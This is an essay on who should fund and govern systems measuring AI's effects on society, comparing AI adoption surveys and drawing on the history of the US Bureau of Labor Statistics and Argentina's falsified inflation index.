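# Who should build and govern the measurement systems that track AI's effects on society

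## What there is to measure, and how to judge who measures it

A measurement system is the set of surveys, records, definitions, staff and publication rules that produces a regular figure, such as the monthly unemployment rate. Governments, companies, universities and foundations have begun to build such systems for artificial intelligence (AI) to track how many firms use it, how it affects jobs and output, how often it causes harm, and what people use it for and think of it. No single body is in charge of the work. The choice of who should do it and who should control them is mostly about institutions, and governments had to make the same choice for employment, prices and the weather long before AI.

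### Effects on society and abilities of models

Many of the best-known numbers about AI measure what a model can do, not its effects on society. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. The developer runs the model on it and counts the right answers, and nobody outside the laboratory has to take part. Effects on society depend on whether firms buy the model, whether their staff use it, and what the staff would have done without it. A model that passes every accountancy exam has no effect on accountancy if no accountant uses it. To measure effects, someone has to question or observe many firms and people more than once, because a single reading cannot show a change.

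Adoption, the share of firms or people who use AI, is the easiest effect to count. Effects on jobs are harder to measure. The US Census Bureau has twice asked firms whether AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 94.6 percent of firms saw no change in the winter of 2023–24 and 95.7 percent saw none two years later, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Firms were judging the effects of their own AI use, so one that lost customers to a rival with better AI could truthfully report no change. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's review for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, adds that such answers become less reliable over time, because a firm that has used AI for years can no longer separate AI's effects from those of other changes it made.

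Productivity is hard to measure for a different reason. National accounts record purchases, and most people pay nothing for AI. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, estimate that around 3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying in May 2025. They also doubt that the accounts would show a change in how firms work. Tables of industrial inputs during the industrial revolution would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the reorganization of work into factories. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, propose separate accounts for the AI sector, whose output they estimate at about $250 billion for 2025. They estimate that this output is growing at roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality, though the rate depends heavily on how one prices a better model.

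Surveys are poorly suited to counting safety incidents, because the count depends on who notices and reports the harm. They work better for habits and beliefs, but they are slow. In a Census household survey from June 2025, 57 percent of adults reported that someone at home had used AI in the past two months. About 35 percent reported searching for information with it, and 14 percent trusted what it gave them, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). The bureau released those answers in April 2026, ten months after collecting them.

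### From a definition to a published figure

The employment answers come from the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is a fair example of how a measurement system works. The bureau first has to define AI. Technical wording confuses respondents, loose wording leads to counting too much or too little, and some workers do not know that the software they use contains AI, so the bureau puts examples in the question itself. It then tests how respondents understand the questions, which statisticians call cognitive testing. The Office of Management and Budget, the part of the president's executive office that clears federal surveys, made its approval of the 2025 AI questions conditional on this testing, according to *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*, the bureau's filing to the office.

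Every two weeks the bureau sends the questionnaire to about 200,000 of some 1.2 million businesses, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The response rate is 10 to 15 percent by Goldschlag's account, which gives 20,000 to 30,000 replies a round. The cycle is too fast for the bureau to edit the replies, but it does adjust the results for firms that didn't answer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. Any such adjustment assumes that these firms resemble the similar firms that answered, which is far from obvious for AI.

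Next the bureau rounds or withholds numbers that might reveal a single firm's answers, which removes about 28 percent of the entries in the tables for individual states. It publishes the results every other Thursday at 10 a.m., and this fixed schedule makes it hard to hold back an unwelcome result. Anyone who controls one of these steps can change the final number without falsifying any answers.

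### Estimates from 9 to 78 percent

Goldschlag collected published estimates of the share of US businesses that used AI in 2025, and they range from 9 to 78 percent. The lowest comes from the Census survey. The highest comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. An index from Ramp falls in between. Ramp manages business expenses, so it can see which of its customers pay for AI.

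| Producer | Whom the figure covers | What counts as using AI | Share of US businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, wording until November 2025 | Employer businesses, by sample | Use in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | 9 percent on average in 2025 |
| Census Bureau, wording since then | The same | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 17 percent in November 2025 |
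| Ramp | Ramp's customers | A payment for an AI product or service | 26 percent in January 2025, 48 percent in February 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms whose senior executives answered | Any AI-related technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles | 78 percent |

A bakery whose owner writes advertisements with a free chatbot would not have counted as using AI under the old Census wording, because advertisements are not what the bakery produces, but it would count under the new wording. Ramp would not count the bakery because the chatbot is free, while the executive survey would. The executive survey also gives a lower figure, 54 percent, for US firms that generate text with language models, which is closer to what most readers have in mind when they hear that a business uses AI.

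Adoption rates also depend on whether firms or workers are counted. A count of firms gives a bakery the same weight as a bank, and large firms use AI far more. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a comparison for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, notes that about 41 percent of individuals surveyed reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. A high share doesn't mean heavy use, however. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged an hour and a half of AI use a week.

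The two Census rows differ by a few words. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began to ask about "any of its business functions", and its figure rose from 10 to 17 percent. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that a software company does not obviously produce "goods", and that the old question missed AI in finance, sales and customer service, where firms use it a great deal. Ramp was right about the defect, and the bureau gave a similar explanation for the change. But the new figures can't be compared with the old ones. Allen calculates that adoption under the old wording grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, and nobody can extend that growth rate past the change in wording. A reader who joined the two series would see adoption jump by 70 percent within weeks, though only the question had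 changed.

Ramp's index is also flawed, because Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American businesses. Goldschlag argues that without reweighting it cannot show national trends. (Goldschlag has co-written Census research on AI use, and Ramp gains publicity from its index, so neither critic is disinterested.) *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), an October post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reported without this warning that more than half of all businesses had paid for AI in September. The figure appears to be Ramp's, which *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives as 55.9 percent for that month. The Census figure for late September and early October was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

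### Why markets supply too little of this

A published statistic is what economists call a public good. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and once it is published, the producer cannot charge people to read it. A company that paid for a proper survey of all American businesses would bear the whole cost, while its rivals could read the results for free. It could sell the data under licence instead, as some companies do, but then most of the people who could use the data would never see it.

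A data series becomes more valuable as it gets longer, because two yearly figures allow one comparison between years and ten allow forty-five. But the costs start in the first year, so a company that expects to change its products or owners within five years has little reason to pay for the early, nearly useless part of a long series.

The argument implies that the market will produce too few figures, and the wrong ones, rather than none. Ramp, payroll processors and AI companies publish figures because they can draw them from records they already keep. These figures cover only their own customers, and Goldschlag points out that a firm may decide at any moment that public statistics are no longer worthwhile. The market leaves out the expensive work of surveying firms that are not customers of any of these companies and asking the same questions for decades. This establishes that someone outside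 the market should pay for that work, but not that a government should, or that whoever pays should also run the survey.

### The 2021 proposal

The US National Academies warned in 2017 that people studying automation were "flying blind", and repeated the phrase in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). The present debate over who should fix this owes much to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI company Anthropic. The paper proposed that governments build a standing capacity to track both what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

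Whittlestone and Clark's argument depends on the difference between measurement and monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring means repeating the measurement over time. Their example is bias in face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type, and IBM updated its product in response. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested more than a hundred systems and found large disparities. Each audit covered only one moment, and companies update their systems constantly, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results.

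They gave governments the central role for practical reasons. Officials who set the questions are more likely to get answers they can use, and a state that does the work itself trains staff who understand the technology. They thought outside researchers could do much of the work, as long as governments set the objectives and kept the core datasets. They observed that projects at think tanks and companies may be short-lived. They predicted that if governments held back, AI companies would write the standards and "mark their own work", and private interests would fund measurement to suit narrow commercial ends.

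Part of that prediction has come true. Companies did move into the gap, including Clark's own employer, which has produced figures from its users' conversations. It is harder to tell whether those figures serve narrow ends. The proposal also has two weaknesses. First, it would limit governments to what an ordinary customer could find out. That excludes usage data (companies' records of what people ask AI systems to do), which Goldschlag thinks surveys could hardly replace. Second, Whittlestone and Clark worry that a measuring body might lose touch with policymakers, but they say little about the risk that policymakers might pressure it.

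### Four models and three tests

Under the public model, a state or an intergovernmental body funds and runs the measurement, as with the Census survey. Under the commercial model, a company does so, either from its own business records or to sell the results. Under the philanthropic model, a university or nonprofit runs the measurement, and foundations or donors pay for most of it. Under the consortium model, several organizations, often including the ones being measured, together fund, supply or govern the measuring body. Real projects mix these models. For example, the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues received money from a British public research council, an American foundation and a Stanford University programme, and several of its researchers work for central banks.

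Three tests help to compare the models. The first is independence, the producer's freedom to choose methods and publish results without approval from those whom the results affect. A restaurant inspector who needs the owner's signature before posting a hygiene grade is not independent, however honest. The Census survey raised the question of independence in an odd way in October 2026, when the bureau began to ask firms about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison found that the bureau attributes the new wording to an executive order. President Trump signed the order in September, and it directs agencies to replace the old term but keeps the old legal definition, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In the industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect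 beyond human ability, so a firm that uses a chatbot for invoices might well answer no, although the phrase in brackets may prevent that. The bureau made this change to carry out a president's instruction, whereas its November 2025 change repaired a faulty question. Two months before the new wording appeared, the Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, had removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026).

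Continuity is the ability to produce comparable figures for decades, through changes of budget, owner and government. If the method of measurement changes, a series may have to start again. Amazon ran a yearly contest that also measured progress in robotics, but ended it after three years. Whittlestone and Clark understood that it did so because the progress was disappointing. Public series are also interrupted. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 left a gap in the Census series at almost the same time as the new wording was introduced.

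Capture is a measuring body's drift towards serving those who fund it, supply its data or are judged by its figures. It can happen without any veto or order, so even a formally independent body can be captured. A house surveyor who gets most jobs through estate agents may gradually come to describe damp more mildly without ever writing anything false. AI adoption figures leave similar room for favourable choices. The 2023 edition of another Census survey, the Annual Business Survey, counted firms that were only testing AI together with firms that used it, while the 2019 figure covered use alone. Nothing suggests that anyone pressured the bureau, and there are good reasons for either count. But a producer whose funders sold AI could choose the larger count every year and never publish a wrong number.

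## How labor statistics bureaus won trust: the United States from 1869 to the 2000s

Employers, unions and presidents have all at times had reason to dislike the official unemployment rate or price index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that produces both figures, gained its safeguards through successive disputes. Joseph Goldberg and William Moye recount most of them in *The First Hundred Years of the Bureau of Labor Statistics* (1985). The bureau published the book for its centenary, and the two historians usually side with the bureau, so their judgments call for more caution than the dates they give.

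### Massachusetts, 1869 to 1873

Labor reformers won the first American office for labor statistics. The abolitionist Wendell Phillips and the reformer George McNeill lobbied Massachusetts for it, and the governor approved it on June 23, 1869, according to Mass Moments' *Massachusetts Bureau of Labor Statistics is Established*. *Origins*, the first chapter of Goldberg and Moye's history, adds that a labor reform party was gaining strength in the state. The new Bureau of Statistics of Labor had to report to the legislature every year on the condition of workers, including their pay, schooling and sanitation.

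Its first chief, Henry Oliver, believed in using government statistics to improve the lives of working families, and McNeill became his deputy. One of their studies found that at least 25,000 children in the state were growing up with little or no schooling, and in 1874, partly because of the bureau's work, the legislature limited factory work by women and children. According to the Boston Fed, business interests strongly disapproved of Oliver's activism, and accusations that the bureau was biased toward labor nearly destroyed it. Employers who expect a report to lead to a law against them have little reason to share their records, and the bureau had few other ways to learn what wages they paid.

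In 1873 Governor William Washburn replaced Oliver with Carroll Wright, a patent attorney and former state senator. Wright had no training in statistics, and by BLS's own account his chief qualification was that he had no ties to the labor reformers.

Wright soon gave the Massachusetts office a reputation for impartiality and took his methods with him when he moved to Washington twelve years later. Goldberg and Moye's chapter *Carroll Wright* describes his rules. He considered mailed forms a failure and instead sent trained agents to firms with a printed list of questions, because an agent could explain a question on the spot and consult the firm's accounts. He kept replies voluntary so that businesses would not see the bureau as an adversary, and he never printed the names of firms that gave information. He published the results whichever side they helped. Over time fewer firms refused to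 answer.

### The federal bureau of 1884

Unions wanted a national bureau as well, and by 1884 both parties had promised one. On June 27 of that year, President Chester Arthur signed an act creating a Bureau of Labor with little power beyond collecting facts. Congress rejected attempts to require that the bureau's head come from the labor movement.

Arthur then took six months to fill the post. Terence Powderly, who led the Knights of Labor, applied for it and brought the president more than 1,500 petitions in his favor. Arthur thought him too controversial and considered several other men with union connections. One report to the president described Wright as "Not a labor man. Excellent statistician", and in January 1885 Arthur chose him. Wright ran the bureau for twenty years. It took its present name in 1913, when Congress placed it in a new Department of Labor.

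Wright won trust without hiding his opinions. He publicly defended collective bargaining and praised the factory system, which he thought far better than the home workshops it had replaced. But he let both employers and unions see how he got his numbers, and he kept his sources secret. In 1898 he promised a San Francisco businessman by telegram that he would conceal the names of the man's plants even from a senator. Samuel Gompers, the union leader, also urged reluctant unions to cooperate with Wright.

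Wright had critics. Robert Giffen, his British counterpart, did not trust field agents with inquiries like Wright's. The economist John Commons, who worked with Wright on one study, thought the agents copied figures accurately without understanding them. Opponents also attacked his wage and price studies as political, according to *History as Prologue*, the closing chapter of Goldberg and Moye's book. Near the end of his career, Wright warned that if a bureau works for or against any public measure, "its days will be few", in a passage Goldberg and Moye quote.

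### The wartime quarrel over the cost of living

The bureau's most serious dispute with the unions concerned its cost-of-living index. The government had developed the index during the First World War for wage negotiations, particularly in shipbuilding. Lehman (1949), in *The Consumers' Price Index*, a paper for a congressional committee, explains the method. Between 1934 and 1936 the bureau recorded what about 14,500 families of wage earners and clerks bought in a year. It then tracked the price of that fixed basket:

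index = 100 × (cost of the basket at today's prices) ÷ (cost of the same basket at base-period prices)

If the basket cost $30 in the base period and costs $36 now, the index is 120. The index measures only prices. A family that spends more because it has moved to a city with a munitions plant has a higher cost of living, but its extra spending does not raise the index.

That hardly mattered until the government used the index to limit wages. In July 1942 the National War Labor Board, which controlled wages during the war, decided a case involving several smaller steel companies known as Little Steel. The index had risen about 15 percent between January 1941 and May 1942, so the board allowed general wage increases of up to 15 percent above the January 1941 level. In October it extended the rule to all industries. Prices kept rising, and by December 1943 the index was 23.5 percent above its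 January 1941 level, so an hour's work at the maximum permitted rate bought about 7 percent less than it had in January 1941.

Unions believed the real loss was much greater. Cheap goods had disappeared from the shops, so families had to buy more expensive ones, and the quality of many goods had fallen while their prices stayed the same. By December 1942 the bureau had dropped cars, refrigerators and silk stockings from the basket because people could no longer buy them, and in early 1943 it revised the weights of foods to allow for rationing. But the index did not count the cost of moving to a new job, or of the restaurant meals and rented rooms on which many war workers depended.

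*Isador Lubin*, the chapter on the wartime bureau, describes the calculations each side made in a dispute over the cost of living. The labor members, George Meany of the American Federation of Labor and R. J. Thomas of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, reported in January 1944 that the true cost of living had risen by at least 43.5 percent. On that estimate, an hour's work at the maximum rate had lost a fifth of its value. The bureau replied that they were "absolutely wrong". William Davis, who chaired both the War Labor Board and a presidential committee on the cost of living, then asked three economists led by Wesley Mitchell to settle the dispute.

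In June 1944 Mitchell's committee concluded that the index had understated the rise to December 1943 by 3 to 4 percentage points, mainly because of falling quality. That would put the true figure at about 27 percent, much closer to the bureau's estimate than to the unions'. In his own report in November, Davis added the committee's correction and another half point for small cities to the official rise of 25.5 percent to September 1944, and arrived at about 30 percent.

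The reviewers had some stake in the result. Two of the three economists worked for federal agencies. Davis's board enforced the wage rule, and he had told the bureau in 1942 that the board "must be in a position to prove" that living costs were not rising substantially. Better evidence came from Detroit, where a union price survey had given very different results from the bureau's. When the union repeated the survey using the bureau's methods, the difference almost disappeared. This supports the bureau's collection of prices, but it does not address goods that were no longer sold or had become worse.

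The unions also had a valid complaint that recalculating the index could not settle. Even the official index showed that prices had risen faster than wages, yet the government kept the 15 percent limit on wage increases after Davis reported that prices had risen 30 percent. The unions were partly objecting to this policy, and they attacked the index because the government had based the policy on it. In June 1944 Meany told the bureau's annual conference with union researchers that the bureau had "obsequiously acquiesced" in a plan to hold down the index instead of prices. Frances Perkins, the Secretary of Labor, ended the conferences.

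### What changed after the war

From June 1944 until early 1947, the bureau printed a note in each monthly release explaining what the index left out, rather than raising the index by the missing points. After the war, wage regulators allowed for five points on top of the official figure, and the bureau mentioned the allowance without adding it to the series. This kept the wartime figures comparable with those before and after, and readers could make the correction themselves.

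The index also got a more accurate name. Perkins opposed any change because people understood "cost of living" and she doubted that a new title would satisfy the critics. Her successor, Lewis Schwellenbach, accepted "Consumers' Price Index for Moderate Income Families in Large Cities" in July 1945. The shorter Consumer Price Index, or CPI, came later.

The dispute ended Ford Hinrichs's career at the bureau, which he had run through the war while defending the index. Secretary Schwellenbach had told Hinrichs he would recommend him for commissioner, but union leaders backed another candidate, and Hinrichs resigned in July 1946. Before leaving, he got Schwellenbach to promise to consult the presidents of the American Economic Association and the American Statistical Association, whose professions had strongly supported Hinrichs, about the choice of commissioner.

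The new commissioner, Ewan Clague, set up two advisory councils in 1947, one of union experts and the other of business experts. Both sides could now examine the bureau's methods before the next dispute. *Ewan Clague*, the chapter on his years in office, reports that he later thought the councils gave General Motors and the United Auto Workers enough confidence to tie wages to the CPI in their contract of May 1948. Congress had cut the bureau's budget so deeply in 1947 that about 700 of its 1,700 employees lost their jobs. It was ready to cut again, but held back now that peace in the car industry depended on the index.

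Consultation also makes a figure harder to change. In 1974 the bureau announced that it would replace the traditional CPI with one for all urban consumers, which would cover about 80 percent of the population instead of about 40 percent. The labor council objected to losing the old index, which many union contracts depended on, and a senator introduced a bill to save it. Congress funded both indexes, and the bureau has published both since 1978. Many contracts and federal programs kept using the narrower one.

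### The Nixon White House and the unemployment rate

Unemployment figures raised a different problem because they came out monthly, including in election months. The journalist Bernard Nossiter reported that President Eisenhower had announced good figures before the 1954, 1956 and 1958 elections. In 1960 Democrats and union leaders wanted the October figure before election day, but the Secretary of Labor refused because the usual release date fell later. Nossiter published it anyway on November 3. It was 6.4 percent, the highest since the recession year of 1958. In 1961 the Labor Department began announcing release dates a year in advance.

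A second rule separated the release of the figures from political comment on them. In the autumn of 1961 *Reader's Digest* accused the department of exaggerating unemployment to win support for new laws. President Kennedy appointed a committee under the economist Robert Gordon, which unanimously rejected the charge in 1962 but recommended a sharper separation between the figures and officials' comments. From 1963 the bureau's professional staff released the numbers, and political appointees made their own statements. President Johnson still commented on good employment figures before their release several times, and Clague protested.

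President Nixon at first strengthened the rules. Soon after he took office in 1969, he asked for statistics to be released promptly and on a regular schedule, and Julius Shiskin, the government's chief statistician, called for an hour between a release and any comment on policy. Relations with the bureau worsened as unemployment rose. In February 1971 the unemployment rate fell from 6.2 to 6.0 percent. The bureau's spokesman called the fall "marginally significant" at the monthly press briefing, while the Secretary of Labor, James Hodgson, simultaneously announced that it was of "great significance". In March Hodgson called another small fall "heartening", while the bureau called the picture "sort of mixed" because employment and hours worked had also fallen. Shortly afterward Hodgson ended the briefings.

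There was a reasonable case for ending the press briefings. Shiskin and the commissioner, Geoffrey Moore, had wanted to end them in 1969 because reporters drew the statisticians into policy questions. But press officers had warned them that it would look political, and by 1971 it did. Reporters could still telephone the bureau's technicians, but nobody from the bureau would speak publicly the next time a secretary exaggerated.

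The bureau still issued written releases, and in one from July 1971 it warned that a technical problem might have overstated the fall in unemployment. Nixon was furious, and the department learned of his anger. Corrected figures later showed a fall half as large. That autumn Moore reorganized the bureau under guidelines from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). He split up the office whose chief had spoken at the briefings and abolished two senior posts, and the people who held them left. Moore described this as better management, but many outsiders saw it as revenge.

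Congressional staff interviewed 65 people and found no evidence of a conspiracy. That finding now looks too generous, given White House papers that became public in 1988, three years after Goldberg and Moye's book. Nixon suspected Jewish officials at the bureau of working against him, and in July 1971 his aide Frederic Malek counted the Jews among its senior staff.

The Joint Economic Committee of Congress responded by holding monthly hearings on the employment figures, where the bureau's officials again had to answer questions in public, but outside the Secretary of Labor's control. OMB formally required the one-hour delay in April 1972. The White House and several agencies had been getting the figures early, but in October 1974 OMB limited early access to the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, who could use them only to brief the president. Peter Brennan, who succeeded Hodgson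 as Secretary of Labor, barred himself from seeing the figures until about an hour before the public did.

### The Boskin Commission

Congress had linked pensions and many other payments to the CPI, and by 1981 almost a third of federal spending rose with the index or related measures. Critics in the Carter administration argued that the CPI exaggerated inflation because of how it treated house prices and mortgage interest. Janet Norwood, the commissioner, kept the official method for the time being, but in 1980 she began publishing five experimental alternatives alongside it each month.

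The same complaint returned on a larger scale in 1995. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, threatened to take the CPI away from the bureau if it did not correct the index within about a month. The Senate Finance Committee instead appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin of Stanford University. They reported in December 1996 that the CPI overstated the annual rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

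About 0.4 of a point came from the fixed basket. Suppose a family buys ten pounds of beef at $4 a pound and ten of chicken at $2, for $60 in all. If beef rises to $6, the same basket costs $80, and the index goes up by a third. But the family can buy less beef and more chicken, so it needs less than $20 extra to live as well as before. Another 0.1 came from the way the index handled shoppers' moves to discount stores. The remaining 0.6 came from new and improved products. The index did not include mobile phones until 1998, for example, so it missed years of falling prices.

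That last part was also the weakest, because nobody can observe how much better off a new product makes its buyers, so the economists had to use their judgment. Critics such as the economist Dean Baker objected that the Senate had chosen people who already believed the index was too high. The result was also convenient for Congress, because a lower index could reduce the deficit without a vote to cut pensions. The commission estimated that an overstatement of that size would add about $690 billion to the federal debt by 2006.

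This was still more useful pressure than Nixon's, because the commission attacked the method in public and estimated the size of each fault. The bureau could test the faults one by one. It never subtracted the commission's 1.1 points from the index, but in January 1999 it adopted a formula for most of the index that allows for substitution between similar items, such as two kinds of apple. In 2002 it began to publish a separate "chained" index, which also allows for shifts between categories such as beef and chicken, while keeping the older series. Congress decided which index to use for which purpose, and in 2017 it chose the chained one for income tax brackets.

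### Statute, directive and custom

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year term for the commissioner | Routine replacement by each new president or secretary | Statute, since 1884 |
| Confidential replies | Use of a firm's or person's answers against them | Custom, then statute from 2002 |
| Release dates fixed in advance | Early release of good news or delay of bad news | Custom from 1961, later an OMB directive |
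| Limits on early access | Leaks, and announcements by politicians before the release | OMB directive |
| Delay before official comment | Confusion of the figure with the government's view of it | OMB directive |
| Published methods | A quiet change of formula to get a better number | Mainly custom, with OMB standards |
| Advisory councils | Disputes over method that surface only after publication | Custom |

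Confidentiality is the clearest case of a custom that needed a law. In the early 1960s the Labor Department used the bureau's wage surveys to set minimum pay for government suppliers. Baldor Electric and ten other companies sued to see the documents behind the tables, and the courts ruled that the companies had a right to examine them. The department withdrew the pay decision rather than hand over the replies, and as of 1985 it had not made another. Wright's promise was kept only because a secretary was willing to give up a regulation. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 ended that dependence by barring agencies from using replies collected under a statistical pledge for nonstatistical purposes without consent. An employee who discloses the replies can go to prison.

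The rules on release are weaker than they look, because OMB, which is part of the president's own executive office, can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. Its *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985) governs the timing of the main economic indicators. OMB (2023) proposed to shorten the delay before official comment from an hour to thirty minutes, and OMB (2024) adopted the change. The American Economic Association's *Comment in Response to 84 FR 14682* (2019) had argued for keeping the hour because it let financial markets tell an objective figure from political comment. The directive also does not prevent mistakes. According to Revell's *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (2026), the bureau released price and employment data at the wrong times in 2024, and the Labor Department's inspector general still wanted more safeguards two years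 later.

No safeguard covers the budget, so Congress can weaken a series by funding a smaller sample or fewer staff, even if its method stays the same. In fiscal year 1982 the bureau lost 12 percent of its budget, and Norwood protected the main national series by dropping smaller ones.

The commissioner's four-year term is the bureau's oldest protection and the easiest to overrate. BLS (1984) credits it with giving the bureau stability and independence, since cabinet officers serve at the president's pleasure. But the law grants the four years "unless sooner removed". After his reelection in November 1972, Nixon asked all his appointees for their resignations. Moore, then commissioner, believed he had no choice and offered his as a formality. He lost his job in January 1973, two months before his term ended. His successor, Shiskin, promised the Senate that he would not resign on request.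 He refused to do so when Gerald Ford became president, and Ford left him in office. The custom of leaving commissioners in office held for half a century, until President Trump dismissed the commissioner in August 2025 over weak employment figures (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

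## Governments in conflict with their own statisticians: Argentina from 2007 and the United States in 2025

Several officials lost their posts in Nixon's quarrel with BLS, but the unemployment rate was not altered. Argentina's government, by contrast, published inflation figures from 2007 that were less than half the true rate, and it later fined economists who published more accurate ones. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of BLS and accused her of falsifying data, the kind of fraud that Argentina's government had committed.

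### How Argentina's government took over the price index

Argentine inflation passed 12 percent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index, as Cavallo (2013) recounts in *Online and Official Price Indexes*.

Some details emerged later in a criminal case. Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, demanded information from Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index. When she refused to supply it on his terms, he replaced her with Beatriz Paglieri. According to the charges, Paglieri photocopied the government's recommended prices every day and used them in place of prices from shops. In August 2024 a court convicted both and gave them suspended three-year sentences, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Guillermo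 Moreno sentenced to three years in jail for INDEC data falsification* (2024). A higher court upheld Moreno's conviction the following year, La Voz reports. Moreno had objected that the trial covered only half a year and could not show how INDEC worked under a whole government. For the later years, the best evidence comes from outside the institute.

### Prices from supermarket websites

INDEC's figures for annual inflation stayed below 9.7 percent during 2007, while surveys showed that people expected 30 percent by the end of the year. But the surveys recorded expectations, not actual price changes, and the private economists who checked prices themselves could afford only small baskets of goods. The government called their samples unrepresentative, and it was right that they were small.

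From October 2007 to March 2011, Alberto Cavallo's software recorded the price of every product on supermarket websites in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela every day, an average of about 20,000 products per shop. The Argentine government could not interfere because the software worked remotely. The collection became the Billion Prices Project, which Cavallo and Roberto Rigobon founded in 2008 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

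Cavallo then calculated an index much as a statistics office would. He divided each product's price by its price the day before and took the geometric mean of these ratios within a category such as milk. If one of two brands rises by 10 percent and the other stays the same, the category rises by √(1.10 × 1.00) − 1, or 4.9 percent. He multiplied the daily means together to get an index for each category, and combined the categories using the official weights:

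supermarket index = sum over all categories of (category's CPI weight ÷ total weight of the categories covered) × category index

He compared the result with the official figures for the same kinds of goods (food, drinks and household products), which make up just under half of the Argentine CPI. The other four countries served as a test of the method. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00 percent online and 3.19 percent in the official figures. In Venezuela, where prices were rising much faster, the figures were 27.43 and 29.38 percent. In Argentina, the online figure was 20.14 percent and the official one was 8.38 percent. Over the whole period, the Argentine online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35 percent.

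To check whether the supermarket was unusual, Cavallo repeated the exercise with a small online shop that served richer customers. To check whether INDEC was pricing goods under price controls, he built an index from the 597 products that had been controlled at some point. Shops raised those prices quickly once each control ended, and over the years they rose about as fast as other prices. He also priced the 45 foods that INDEC used to define extreme poverty. Their prices had risen 91 percent by March 2011, against 31 percent in INDEC's figures. During a farmers' strike in March 2008, the online price of this basket jumped, while the official price hardly moved.

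Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of the online inflation rate. He inferred that someone was changing the final total, which only a handful of people saw, rather than thousands of separate prices. This is a guess based on the shape of a curve, and the charges against Paglieri describe changes to individual prices. Both accounts may be true, since the charges go back to January 2007 and Cavallo's data begin that October.

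The false index distorted other statistics. INDEC used food prices to count the poor, so it reported a poverty rate of 9.9 percent in early 2011, when Cavallo's prices implied 25.9 percent. Statisticians calculate real economic growth by removing price rises from the value of output. Using the official CPI would have produced implausible growth of more than 10 percent for several years running, so the government used a higher inflation rate that few voters followed.

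### Fines for publishing another number

In early 2011 Moreno's department began to penalize consultancies that published their own inflation estimates. By July it had fined at least nine consultancies 500,000 pesos each, about $122,000, and filed a criminal complaint against the managers of another, according to MercoPress' *Argentina files criminal charges against consulting firm for publishing inflation data* (2011). Those fined included Bevacqua, the index director Moreno had removed. Provincial governments, which depend on federal money, also came under pressure, and seven announced they would stop publishing inflation figures.

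The department fined the consultancies under a fair-trade law against misleading advertising. Marval, the law firm that defended one of them, reports in *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013) that the only evidence the department admitted was INDEC's own reports on the consultancies' methods. In May 2013 the appeals court cancelled the fines it had reviewed, mostly because a consultancy that reports on prices is not advertising anything, and in October the Supreme Court let three of those rulings stand. The appeals judges did not need to decide whether the fines violated free speech, so a government with a better-drafted law might have won.

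An independent inflation figure remained available in the meantime because a congressional committee on freedom of speech collected private estimates and published them without naming the economists who produced them. In March 2013 the official inflation rate was 10.58 percent and the opposition's figure was 24.43 percent, according to Quartz.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose members must supply accurate economic data, found Argentina in breach of that duty in July 2011. It censured the country on February 1, 2013, its first censure of any member, as Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* notes. The government still did not restore the index by the IMF's deadline of September 2013, and the index was restored only after voters had changed the government.

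### Rebuilding the index, 2016 to 2026

President Mauricio Macri declared a "statistics emergency" when he took office in December 2015. INDEC had no usable price index, so in January 2016 it referred the public to those of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis while it built a new one. Bevacqua returned briefly as technical director and estimated that the work would take about eight months. According to Amstat News, she was ordered to finish in two and replied that the result would not be credible.

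In June 2016 Jorge Todesca, INDEC's new head, published the first inflation figure, which showed that prices had risen 4.2 percent in May, more than markets had expected. In November the IMF's board declared the CPI in line with international standards and lifted the censure (IMF, 2016).

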